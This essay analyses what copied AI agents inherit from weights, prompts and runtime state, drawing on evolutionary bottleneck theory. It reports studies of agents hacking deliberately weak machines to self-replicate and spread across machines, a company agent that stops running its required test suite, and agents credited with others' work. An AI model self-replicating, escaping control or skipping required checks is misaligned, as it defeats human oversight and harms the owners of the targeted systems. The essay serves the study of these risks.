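# What copied AI agents inherit: restarting from weights compared with copying the full running state

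## What an AI agent consists of and what a copy can inherit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again. Every part of the program is data on a computer, so its operator can copy it, and so can the agent itself if it has enough access. In a fresh restart, the new agent gets only the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and a seed prompt, the fixed text that sets its role and goal. In a full-state copy, it also gets the runtime state, which is everything the original agent has accumulated since launch. A partial handoff passes on a selection or summary of that state. The choice affects which habits outlast the agent that acquired them, and whether a population of agents can evolve in the biological sense.

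Suppose a software company starts an agent on 1 September to maintain its code. The two-page seed prompt includes an instruction to run the full test suite before merging any change. By 1 October the agent has written sixty notes in a memory folder, built two scripts for recurring jobs, received an access token for the company's server and left comments on about a hundred tickets. Its behavior has also changed. The agent recorded in an early note that the test suite is slow and often times out, and it now skips the suite before most merges.

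The company then makes two copies with the same weights and prompt. The fresh restart begins with only the two-page prompt. It has no record of the tickets, scripts or time-outs, and it will most likely run the full suite before its first merge. The full-state copy begins in the middle of the parent's current task, perhaps mid-sentence, with the notes, scripts and token, and it will most likely skip the suite.

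### The parts of an agent

Until recently, designers had little reason to ask what a copy inherits. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes most language-model agents as episodic, meaning that they do a task and then reset. It uses "always-on" only for agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current prompt or task, whether or not they run continuously. The company's agent fits that description.

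The agent's weights and seed prompt stay fixed while it runs. Running a model reads the weights without changing them, so after a month the file is identical to the one the company loaded. An operator can train the model further on the agent's records, but this produces a new file.

The context window is the text that the model can read at a given step. It grows with each action and result, and when it fills up, the surrounding software drops or summarises the older parts. For each token in the context window (a word or a piece of a word), the model computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses again when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Memory files are notes that the agent writes to disk and reads back later, so they remain when the context window is cleared.

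Tools and code include the harness (the program that feeds text to the model and carries out its actions) and any scripts the agent has written. Ding and colleagues also count "trigger" conditions, which are rules for when an agent acts unprompted, and ledgers of open tasks. In practice, these are stored in memory files or code.

A password or token is a short string that can be copied exactly, but whether it grants access depends on the issuer, who can revoke a token, let it expire or tie it to one machine. A stored credential can also keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse, as Ding and colleagues point out. In that case, a full-state copy gives a second agent the same access.

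Material on outside systems, such as the agent's ticket comments, is not part of the agent. Both copies face the same ticket system. Restarting an agent leaves outside systems unchanged, so material on them can still reach a new agent. In September 2026, Lacsina's *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reported researchers' account of thousands of AI agents that had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. An agent that visits such a page can pick up what earlier agents wrote there, no matter how its operator started it.

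| Part | Can it be copied exactly? | Does it change during operation? | Fresh restart | Partial handoff | Full-state copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No, unless someone retrains the model | Passes on | Passes on | Passes on |
| Seed prompt | Yes | No | Passes on | Passes on | Passes on |
| Context window | Yes, as text | At every step | Does not pass on | Excerpt or summary | Passes on |
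| Key-value cache | Yes, on matching software and hardware | At every step | Does not pass on | Usually not; the copy computes a new one from the text it gets | Passes on, directly or by recomputation |
| Memory files | Yes | Whenever the agent writes to them | Do not pass on | Selected files or a digest | Pass on |
| Tools and code | Yes | Yes, if the agent can write or configure them | Launch version only | Launch version and selected additions | Pass on |
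| Credentials | The string, yes; the access, only if the issuer allows it | Yes: issuers add, renew and revoke them | Only those supplied at launch | A selection | Pass on, where still valid |
| Material on outside systems | No; it stays where it is | Yes | Not handed over, but the copy may find it | Perhaps a pointer to it | Pointers; parent and copy share the original |

The partial-handoff column covers a wide range because someone or something has to choose what to include. According to Ding and colleagues, summarizing memory can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, even when the summary still scores well on general recall. A copy of the company's agent might thus inherit the information that the test suite is unreliable, but not which test hangs or on which machine, which it would need to know to fix the problem.

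A full-state copy is identical to its parent only at the moment of copying. Language models usually pick each token at random from a weighted list, so the parent and copy can diverge within a sentence even if they receive the same input.

### How large the parts are, and how much of them can vary

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, gives a sense of scale. It has about 70.6 billion weights, which at 16 bits (two bytes) each fill about 140 GB. Meta's published configuration for the model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers per head and a context window of 131,072 tokens. Each head stores one key and one value for every token, so the cache takes

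2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

The cache for a full context window of 131,072 tokens takes up about 43 GB. At roughly four characters per token, the English text behind it takes up about 0.5 MB, some 80,000 times less. A two-page seed prompt takes up a few kilobytes.

The cache can be much larger than the text, but it is computed entirely from the text and the weights, so anyone who has both can rebuild it in seconds to minutes on datacentre hardware. The rebuilt cache may not match the original exactly, because different hardware or software rounds numbers slightly differently, and these small differences occasionally change which token the model chooses. If a server has discarded old text but kept cache entries computed while that text was present, the remaining text is not enough to reproduce those entries, because they depend partly on the discarded text.

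Bytes are therefore a poor measure of how much a copy inherits. Biologists use the term bottleneck for a stage of the life cycle at which little passes from parent to offspring. A fresh restart moves 140 GB, but it is a narrow bottleneck if every agent in the company runs the same weights file, because the file then contains no information about which agent was the parent. If the company used eight different models, the choice of file could distinguish at most eight kinds of parent, which is three bits of information. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token in the context window can carry up to 17 bits, and a full window up to 2.2 million. Real text is repetitive and carries much less than that, but still far more than three bits.

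The width of the bottleneck thus depends on the information passing through it that could have been different had the parent been different. Let *W* be the weights, *S* the seed prompt and *C* everything the copy receives. The conditional entropy *H*(*C* | *W*, *S*) measures this information as the uncertainty about *C* that remains once *W* and *S* are known. For a fresh restart, *C* consists of *W* and *S*, so the entropy is zero. Adding the cache to a full-state copy that already includes the text does not change the entropy, apart from the two qualifications above.

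*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, describes tests in which agents installed copies of a model on other machines. In most successful runs, the agent sent the weights from its own machine. In a smaller fraction, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, without any suggestion from the testers. The copy was the same even when the parent machine supplied none of the weights.

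The size of a copy does affect how easily it can be detected. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly remarked on how much noise it would make to send 100 GB through a company network for every newly hacked machine. Fresh restarts and full-state copies make almost the same amount of noise, so an agent that can move its weights can also move its memories, since half a megabyte of text and a folder of notes add next to nothing to the transfer.

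### Inheritance, selection and retention

Variable information sets an upper limit on what a copy can inherit, but it doesn't measure how much of the parent's behaviour the copy will show. A megabyte of logs may change nothing, while one line ("skip the test suite, it times out") may change a great deal. We therefore also need a measure of behaviour, and evolutionary theory explains why one is useful.

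*The Units of Selection* (1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, gives three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population must differ, the differences must pass to some degree from parent to offspring, and individuals with different traits must leave different numbers of offspring. These conditions don't require genes or living things, so they apply to agents unchanged. Agents that start out identical soon differ because of random sampling and the different work they do. They may well leave different numbers of copies, if only because operators copy the ones that perform well. Whether the differences are passed on depends on how the agents are copied. If every copy is a fresh restart from the same weights file and seed prompt, it inherits nothing that earlier agents acquired, so acquired habits can't accumulate through selection.

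Retention, written *r*, measures the middle condition for a single trait:

*r* = (copy's starting value − launch value) / (parent's value − launch value).

The launch value is how an agent behaves just after starting from the weights and the seed prompt. Suppose the company's agent ran the full test suite before 95% of merges at launch and before 35% after a month, and a copy given a one-page summary starts at 65%. The copy's retention for this habit is *r* = (65 − 95) / (35 − 95) = 0.5, so it starts with half of the parent's change from its launch behaviour. A fresh restart has *r* = 0, and a full-state copy has *r* = 1 or close to it.

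Each value of *r* applies to one trait and one way of copying, so one agent can have many values. For example, a summary might carry over the full list of open tickets but lose the agent's tone with customers. Each value is also an average, because a single copy's behaviour on a single task is partly chance. Measuring it requires many copies, all tested on the same set of tasks before they gather experience of their own. *r* is undefined if the parent still has the launch value for that trait. A summary could push *r* above 1 by turning an occasional shortcut into a written rule, but the range from 0 to 1 is enough for simple models.

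Retention describes a copy only at the moment it starts running. The company's fresh restart begins at *r* = 0, but it then reads its predecessor's comments on the tickets ("suite timed out again, merged without it") and may be skipping the tests within a week. It may also develop the same habit without the comments' influence, after running into the same time-outs. An observer who first checked after a week could mistake a habit acquired in either way for one inherited when the copy was made.

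### What replication tests have shown

This matters more if agents can make copies without an operator. Researchers have tested that ability since at least 2023, and their definitions of a copy affect what it must inherit. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica by its model weights, application code and runtime environment. "Runtime environment" here means the software the model needs to run, not the state an agent has built up. Air and colleagues count weights, harness and prompts. Under either definition, a fresh restart counts as a complete success even if the agent loses a month of notes.

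The first claim of success to draw wide attention came from Fudan University in late 2024. Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* reports that agents built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B replicated in 50 to 90% of trials. The claim is now mainly of historical interest, because work of that period gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. In 2025, *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided replication into component tasks. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. Models could rent cloud machines and extract weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the benchmark, cautioned that passing every component would not guarantee end-to-end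 replication. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 put success on such evaluations at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023.

The Palisade study of May 2026 tested the steps together, including the break-in. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, but it was installing another model's weights because it has no access to its own. In one run, a chain of copies spread through three further machines in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each agent forwarded the original prompt to the next, so each copy started fresh, and the prompt included nothing that earlier copies had learned about breaking in. The targets had deliberate weaknesses and no layered defences. Palisade's public simulator uses these results to project 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumes an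 unlimited supply of such targets, and the researchers call the figure an upper limit, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports.

The same study includes a small example of a partial handoff. The open models split the work between two agents. The first broke in, then started the second with an empty context and gave it the stolen login details and an objective. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the biggest drop in success came at this handoff. The first agent gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second found the model files in only 26%. The second agent also had a different task, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from missing context.

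*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), based on work for the AI company Anthropic, reported tests of self-replication on cheap consumer devices. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each machine rather than a copy of itself, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat* explains. In another part of the work, instances of the small model Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.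 The weights stayed the same, so the notes are the likeliest source of the gain.

Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere have built a working prototype of a computer virus that runs a language model on the graphics processors of the machines it infects, as Clark describes in *Import AI 467*.

The strength of the evidence from such demonstrations is disputed. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it does not include the models that produced the strongest results above. They also warned that artificial test settings may not predict behaviour in deployment, which applies equally to the newer tests.

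A self-sustaining population would have to find its own machines and replace copies at least as fast as people shut them down. As of mid-October 2026, there are no public reports of such a population outside a test. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with local language models. The Romanian news agency Mediafax noted in *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* that Anthropic's October results do not mean that an AI system has already spread by itself across the internet. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software faults, because a population that survived by avoiding notice would be slow to show up in public reports.

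## What bottlenecks do in the reproduction of organisms

Nearly all large organisms begin as a single cell, even when their parents have trillions. *The Evolution of Multicellularity* (Grosberg and Strathmann, 2007) describes growth from one spore or fertilised egg as the rule for virtually all multicellular life in water and most of it on land. Starting this way seems to put offspring at a disadvantage, because a lone cell is easy to kill and has to build every organ again, whereas a cutting or a bud starts with working tissue. An agent restarted from its weights has a similar disadvantage, since it has to work without its predecessor's notes. Biologists have proposed several benefits that could outweigh the disadvantage in organisms. Some would also follow from restarting an agent, while others depend on features that many agents lack.

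### Rebuilding the body from one cell

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins gave one explanation for the single-cell stage. Shortform's *Richard Dawkins*, a summary of his ideas, presents this stage as a puzzle that remains after we know why genes grouped into cells and cells into bodies.

Dawkins imagined two plants that float on the sea like lily pads. The spreading plant keeps growing at its edges, and occasionally a piece breaks off and drifts away. The seeding plant stops growing at a certain size and releases single cells, each of which can grow into a new pad.

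Suppose a mutation occurs in one cell at the edge of the spreading plant. The cell's descendants form a patch beside the unaltered tissue. If the altered cells grow faster, their patch expands, so selection can improve the cells. But selection can hardly redesign the pad, because the plant never builds one from the beginning. In the seeding plant, a mutation in a released cell ends up in every cell of the new pad and acts from the first division onwards. A small change in how the first few cells divide can alter the shape of the whole plant. Complex organs evolve through many changes of this kind, so Dawkins concluded that they need a life cycle that keeps returning to one cell. In the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he compared this return to an engineer going back to the drawing board instead of modifying an existing machine.

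The argument explains what a lineage can become over many generations. It explains less well why the single-cell stage persists in the meantime, since an individual that bears the disadvantages of that stage today gains nothing from organs its descendants evolve a million years later. Grosberg and Strathmann's explanations rely on benefits that can appear within a few generations.

### Harmful mutations and conflict between cells

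*One cell, two cell, red cell, blue cell* (Grosberg and Strathmann, 1998) sets out the hypotheses that a single-cell stage helps a lineage get rid of harmful mutations and that it reduces conflict between genetically different cells in the same body.

Both hypotheses depend on genetic differences between the cells of a body, and cell division produces such differences. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, estimates that each division of a human cell adds about 1.8 single-letter changes to its DNA. Two cells whose common ancestor is 40 divisions back would therefore differ at about 144 places, mostly in DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

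Suppose a tenth of a parent's cells carry a harmful mutation. If each offspring starts from a large random sample of those cells, almost all offspring inherit some mutant cells, and the healthy cells can mask the harm. If each offspring starts from one cell, nine in ten are free of the mutation and one in ten has it in every cell. The fully mutant offspring are more likely to die or fail to reproduce, and the mutation disappears with them. The single-cell stage exposes the mutation to selection but does not repair it.

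A large founding group doesn't always prevent this. Grosberg and Strathmann discuss a 1994 model by the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov in which how closely the founding cells are related matters more than how many there are. If they all descend from one recent ancestor, the burden of harmful mutations rises little as the group gets larger. If they are distant relatives, it can rise sharply. Plant cells have rigid walls and stay where they form, so a runner or shoot often consists of closely related cells. Animal cells can move around, so a bud may collect mutations from all over the body. Competition between cells can also reduce the harmful mutations passed to offspring if it weeds out damaged cells before the founding group forms.

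The conflict hypothesis concerns defectors, which are cells that gain from harming the body. Slime moulds, which live in soil as separate cells and gather into a single structure when food runs out, provide some of the clearest cases. About a fifth of the gathered cells form a stalk and die, while the rest become spores at the top. Some mutants contribute nothing to the stalk. In mixed groups, they produce more than their share of the spores because other cells build the stalk. A group of only these mutants has no stalk and probably spreads its spores poorly.

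When a body grows from a single defector cell, all of its cells descend from that defector, so they have no cooperators to exploit. Most defector strains of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, for example, survive only alongside normal strains. On their own, they form abnormal structures and die out. Cancers rarely outlive their hosts for a similar reason. One exception is a contagious tumour of dogs that has spread for at least two centuries. Its cells pass directly from dog to dog, mainly through mating, licking and biting, so they never have to build a new body.

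Some defectors can pass through the bottleneck, however. Some slime-mould strains contribute less to the stalk when mixed with other strains but build a normal one when alone. Grosberg and Strathmann consider mutations for such conditional defection less likely than mutations for unconditional defection. They add that if the ability to switch has any drawback, it becomes a net disadvantage once every cell in the body has it.

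### Three measures of reproduction

Bottleneck width is one of three measures that Godfrey-Smith uses to compare what he calls collective reproducers: things that reproduce and are made of parts that also reproduce. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains them in a review of his book:

- *B*, for bottleneck, measures how far the collective narrows between generations.
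- *G*, for germ line, measures how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, such as the cells that produce eggs and sperm.
- *I*, for integration, measures how far the parts of the new collective depend on one another and work as a unit.

A paradigm case of reproduction scores high on all three measures, and a marginal case scores low. Humans are a paradigm case because we grow from one cell, set aside the cells for eggs and sperm early in life, and have organs that can't live alone. Godfrey-Smith's diagram places humans closer to oaks and *Volvox* than to aspens and buffalo herds, according to *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with the same title as the book. *Volvox* is a green alga that forms ball-shaped colonies with separate cells for swimming and reproduction.

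An oak grows from an acorn, which starts as one fertilised cell. An aspen can make seeds too, but it also sends up new trunks from its roots, so a grove of hundreds of trees may be a single connected plant. Each new trunk grows out of existing tissue without returning to one cell. A buffalo herd is an even more marginal case of reproduction, because it grows and splits, many of its members breed, and a buffalo can survive without its herd.

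The measures also help explain why selection between cells is weak in some bodies. A skin cell that divides fast still leaves no descendants in the next generation, because skin doesn't produce eggs or sperm. A cell's long-term success therefore depends on its location rather than its traits. Godfrey-Smith calls this loss of evolutionary potential among the parts "de-Darwinizing". A strict germ line can limit conflict between cells in much the same way as a narrow bottleneck.

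O'Connor doubts that single scores can capture properties like these. She asks how a biologist should score the fidelity of inheritance in a population that passes on some traits reliably and others poorly. Godfrey-Smith answers that biologists can use rough scores, such as high, intermediate and low, and treat the scheme as an aid to thinking. O'Connor replies that even rough scores can hide relevant differences. For agents, retention avoids this problem because it applies to one trait at a time.

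### How a bottleneck divides variation

Basic probability shows how the number of founding cells affects variation. Suppose a parent has a very large number of cells, a fraction *p* of them mutant, and each offspring starts from *n* cells drawn at random. If *K* of these are mutant, the offspring's mutant fraction is *X* = *K*/*n*. *K* has a binomial distribution with variance *np*(1 − *p*), so the variance between offspring is

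Var(*X*) = *np*(1 − *p*) / *n*² = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

To find the variance within an offspring, score each mutant cell as 1 and each normal cell as 0. An offspring with mutant fraction *X* then has an internal variance of *X*(1 − *X*). The average over all offspring is

E[*X*] − E[*X*²] = *p* − (*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*n*).

The two variances always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance among the parent's own cells. The bottleneck therefore determines how much variation lies between offspring and how much lies within them, but on average it doesn't change the total. For *p* = 0.1, the results are as follows.

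| Founding cells (*n*) | Variance between offspring | Expected variance within offspring | Offspring with no mutant cells | Offspring with only mutant cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 81% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |

When each offspring grows from a single cell, all the variation is between offspring, and defectors have no normal cells to exploit until new mutations arise. If each offspring starts from ten cells instead, selection between offspring has only a tenth as much variance to act on, and most offspring contain both defectors and normal cells.

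The formulas assume that the draws are independent and that both kinds of cell multiply equally well afterwards. Related founders are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between the types of any two founders, the variance between offspring becomes *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. Ten founders with ρ = 0.5 give a variance of 0.0495, slightly more than two unrelated founders. With ρ = 1, ten founders give the same variance as one, which is why close ancestry limits the mutation burden in Kondrashov's model.

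Repeated sampling also causes genetic drift, which makes each lineage more uniform while the lineages diverge from one another. Without new mutations or selection, the expected variance within offspring is multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*) each generation, where *n* is the number of founders. With ten founders, the expected variance falls to less than half of the original parent's after seven generations.

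Pinot meunier, a grape used in champagne, is an exception because its growers don't sample cells at random. As Godfrey-Smith explains, the plant's growing tips have three layers of cells, one of which carries a mutation that makes the plant smaller and its fruit ripen earlier. Growers propagate the vine from cuttings, and each cutting includes all three layers. The mixture has survived for hundreds of years without sorting into mutant and normal plants. A mutant cell in a French vine is more closely related to the mutant cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the normal cells beside it. A seed would not carry the mutation, because pollen and ovules come from a layer without it.

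### When a wider bottleneck reverses evolution

The sampling formulas give the amount of variation available at each level, but they can't predict the outcome when selection between cells opposes selection between groups. Nitschke, Black and colleagues (2023) simulated this conflict on a computer in *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations*, first posted on bioRxiv in 2022.

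Their model has a fixed number of separate patches, 100 in most runs, each with a limited food supply. The cells in a patch eat, divide and produce waste, which eventually kills fast-growing and slow-growing cells at the same rate. Cells differ only in growth rate. A daughter cell usually inherits its parent's rate, but in 1% of divisions the rate moves up or down by a small step. After a fixed period, the simulation replaces all the patches at once. It starts each new patch with a set number of cells from one parent patch, chosen at random with a higher chance for patches that have more living cells.

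The conflict arises when the period is long. Within a patch, fast-growing cells outnumber slow-growing ones. But a patch full of fast-growing cells uses up its food early, and most of its cells have died by the time the next patches form. Patches with slow-growing cells peak later, so they have more survivors at that point and leave more offspring patches. Selection between patches was stronger with a single founding cell. The average growth rate fell from 3.0 to about 1.5 in the model's units, and the patches became larger.

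With two to five founding cells, evolution moved in the same direction but more slowly. Fast and slow cells now competed from the moment a patch formed. Different mixtures of founders also produced patches of similar size, which weakened selection between patches. With 15 founders, selection within patches almost balanced selection between them, and the average growth rate fluctuated widely. With 20, the direction reversed, and growth rates rose generation after generation without settling.

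The reversal point depends on the details of the model. In runs with 500 patches, where chance had less effect on which patches reproduced, the researchers found no reversal. The conflict also depends on timing. When the period was short, patches of fast-growing cells were also the largest, so selection favoured fast growth at both levels and a narrow bottleneck wasn't needed to limit it.

Even rare narrow bottlenecks made a large difference. The average growth rate fell again when most new patches had 20 founders but about 5% had only one. A patch that starts from one slow-growing cell is nearly uniform, and its offspring stay nearly uniform for many generations even if they have 20 founders each. A lineage can therefore get much of the benefit of a single-cell stage by passing through one only occasionally.

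Nitschke and colleagues list several simplifications in their model: all patches reproduce at the same moment, cells never move between established patches, and cells don't die until waste builds up. If cells could die from the start, many small founding groups would die out by chance, which might favour wider bottlenecks. The model can be run only as a simulation, so it gives no general formula for the reversal point. Preliminary runs in which bottleneck size could evolve were inconclusive.

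### Which effects apply to agents

A single-cell stage has four effects that could matter for agents: rebuilding the body, discarding damage, moving variation to the level of offspring and aligning the interests of the parts. The biological studies didn't test software agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference.

Rebuilding carries over fairly directly from organisms to agents. Suppose the company wants its agent to organise notes by component instead of by date. If it changes the seed prompt and starts a fresh agent, that agent can organise its whole memory by component from the first note. A full-state copy given the same instruction begins with sixty notes sorted by date, and perhaps a script that expects that order. It can reorganise them, but only while continuing the parent's work, and the old layout may persist in places. The difference between the two agents resembles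 the one between Dawkins's seeding and spreading plants.

The comparison has two limits. In organisms, the change arises as a mutation in the founding cell, whereas here a person edits the prompt. An agent also rebuilds much less than an animal, which has to grow a brain from a fertilised egg. The weights file already contains everything the model learned in training. A fresh restart rebuilds only the notes, scripts and working habits that come after training, so a change to the prompt can't reshape the model itself.

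**Discarding damage** is the function of a bottleneck that applies most directly to AI agents. An egg doesn't inherit its parent's scars or worn joints, and a fresh restart doesn't inherit corrupted notes, expired tokens or a habit of skipping tests. Restarting an agent can even introduce fewer errors than reproduction does, because human cells acquire new mutations when they divide, while a computer can copy a weights file exactly. However, damage in the weights or the seed prompt reaches every copy, just as a mutation in an egg reaches every cell of the body.

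Under the mutation hypothesis, a harmful mutation disappears because its carriers fail to reproduce, which leaves useful mutations in place. A restart instead removes an agent's bad habits by erasing its entire runtime state, including useful information such as the note that explains which test hangs.

**Moving variation to the level of offspring** requires a population of varied parts inside the agent, and memory entries could form one. Suppose six of the agent's sixty notes are advice to skip the test suite, so *p* = 0.1. If each copy receives one note chosen at random, the variance between copies is 0.09, as with a single founding cell. If each receives ten different notes, the variance falls to about 0.0076, slightly below the 0.009 in the table because drawing without repeats from only sixty notes reduces the variance. Full-state copies receive all sixty notes, preserving the whole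 mixture as cuttings of Pinot meunier do, so copies made from the same parent at the same moment don't differ.

A fresh restart receives no notes, so it deletes this variation rather than moving it between levels. In this respect, a single-cell stage is most like a very small partial handoff, such as one note from which the copy builds the rest of its memory. The calculation also treats all notes as equal, as if they were cells. But the agent might follow one note at every merge and leave another unopened, so the share of notes that recommend a shortcut may be a poor guide to how often the agent takes it.

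**Aligning the interests of the parts** requires competition as well as variation. The parts' interests are aligned when the traits that help a part get copied also help the whole. In a single agent, they could conflict if the memory software keeps the notes that the agent retrieves most often. A vague note that matches almost every search would survive even if it never helped with a task, and it could displace a precise note about a rare fault.

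A team of agents is a closer match to the slime mould. Suppose an operator runs teams of ten and copies the members that close the most tickets. This rule would favour an agent that closes tickets after others have done the work, even though it adds nothing to the team's output. If the operator starts each new team from full-state copies of a single member, a team of such agents soon has no finished work to claim, and the operator can see that it fails. If each new team starts from a mixture of ten members, agents that claim others' work can persist. An agent that does its own work when there is none to claim could survive even the single-member bottleneck, as the conditional slime-mould strains do.

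Starting every team from the original weights and prompts would end this competition to be copied, because changes a member picked up while running would not pass to the next team, just as mutations in a skin cell do not pass to offspring. An agent without competing notes or teammates has no such conflict for a bottleneck to reduce.

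## Copies started from a weights file: where heritable variation comes from

An exact copy of a weights file adds no variation. If the company starts a hundred agents from one file and one seed prompt, and later starts ten thousand more from copies of that file, the last agent begins with the same weights and the same two-page prompt as the first. Selection therefore has no inherited differences to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares several ways a language model could reproduce and classifies copying the weights file as replication that cannot evolve.

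Variation among fresh restarts has to come from something other than the copying. Agents started from the same file behave differently, operators rewrite prompts, and developers compress, retrain and combine weights files. The next fresh restart inherits a change only if it is in the weights file or seed prompt that the restart uses.

### Differences that end with the run

Most of the visible differences between agents with the same file and prompt come from random sampling of tokens. Suppose the company's agents skip the test suite before 5% of merges at launch, and a hundred of them make 20 merges each. By chance alone, about 36 will never skip the suite and about 26 will skip it at least twice. If an operator copies only the 36 with clean records, the copies will still skip the suite before 5% of merges, just as copies of the other agents would, because the clean records came from luck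 that didn't change the weights file.

A model's output can still vary when random sampling is switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large open model 1,000 times for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman. They set the temperature to zero so that the model always chose its most probable token, but still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

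The researchers traced the differences to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. That order affects the rounding, which occasionally changes the chosen token. When they fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

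*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this kind of noise has a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is nearly certain to run the tests will therefore run them on any server. One that is close to undecided may act differently from one hour to the next, and a copy does not inherit the outcome in either case.

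Distinguishing an inherited difference from noise takes repeated trials. If agents started from one file skip tests before 5% of merges and agents started from another skip them before 10%, the company needs about 220 trial merges with each file before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Comparing two agents over a day's work would provide almost no evidence about their files.

### Edits to the seed prompt

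An agent restarted from weights inherits every edit to its seed prompt, including typos. Prompts are easy to vary because an agent can usually still work after someone changes a sentence in its instructions.

Some researchers already breed prompts. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* co-written by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The paper's examples include Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two systems that improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. The researchers call this a breeder scenario because people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce.

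The prompt adds no variation if it is never edited, as in Palisade's chain of copies, which all received the original prompt. If an agent writes what it has learned into the next agent's prompt, it passes on part of its runtime state, which makes this a partial handoff rather than a fresh restart. So under strict fresh restarts, prompt edits have to come from an operator or a separate program.

### Changes to the weights file

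**Compression** stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on a smaller machine. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original. Every copy made from the compressed version inherits the rounded weights.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether such rounding affects the refusal of harmful requests in three chat models with three to four billion parameters. Rerunning the unchanged weights of two of them gave identical text every time, so server noise played no part. The 8-bit versions wrote different text for most prompts and changed the judged outcome on 3 to 10% of them, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates hardly moved. Some 4-bit versions shifted the rates. In certain tests, one model complied with harmful requests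 more often, another complied less often, and the third showed no significant change.

Kaya then added random changes of the same size to the weights. Their average effect was close to zero, so the shifts depended on the specific rounding errors. Two 4-bit versions of one model could therefore behave differently, and an operator can't predict the inherited change from the number of bits alone.

Stronger compression has produced larger changes. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports tests of three models on questions designed to reveal stereotyping. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to 6 to 21% of the questions they had answered without bias at full precision, and standard quality measures did not detect the difference. A company that compressed a model to save memory could pass such a change to a thousand agents without knowing it.

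However, compression does not add new variation in each generation. Rounding a file again to the same sixteen values changes nothing, and copying the compressed file can't restore the lost digits.

**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on new examples and saves the result as a new file, whose copies inherit whatever the training changed. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced this kind of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. They compared models by their metadata and documentation, which list properties such as licence, language and task. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs.

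Fine-tuned models with the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent. Purely random mutation would have the opposite effect. To see why, represent each model's traits as a point, and let child *i* differ from its parent by *m* + *e*ᵢ. Here *m* is a shift that all the children share, and *e*ᵢ is an independent random change with mean zero and mean squared length σ². The expected squared distances are

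parent to child: |*m*|² + σ²,

child to child: 2σ².

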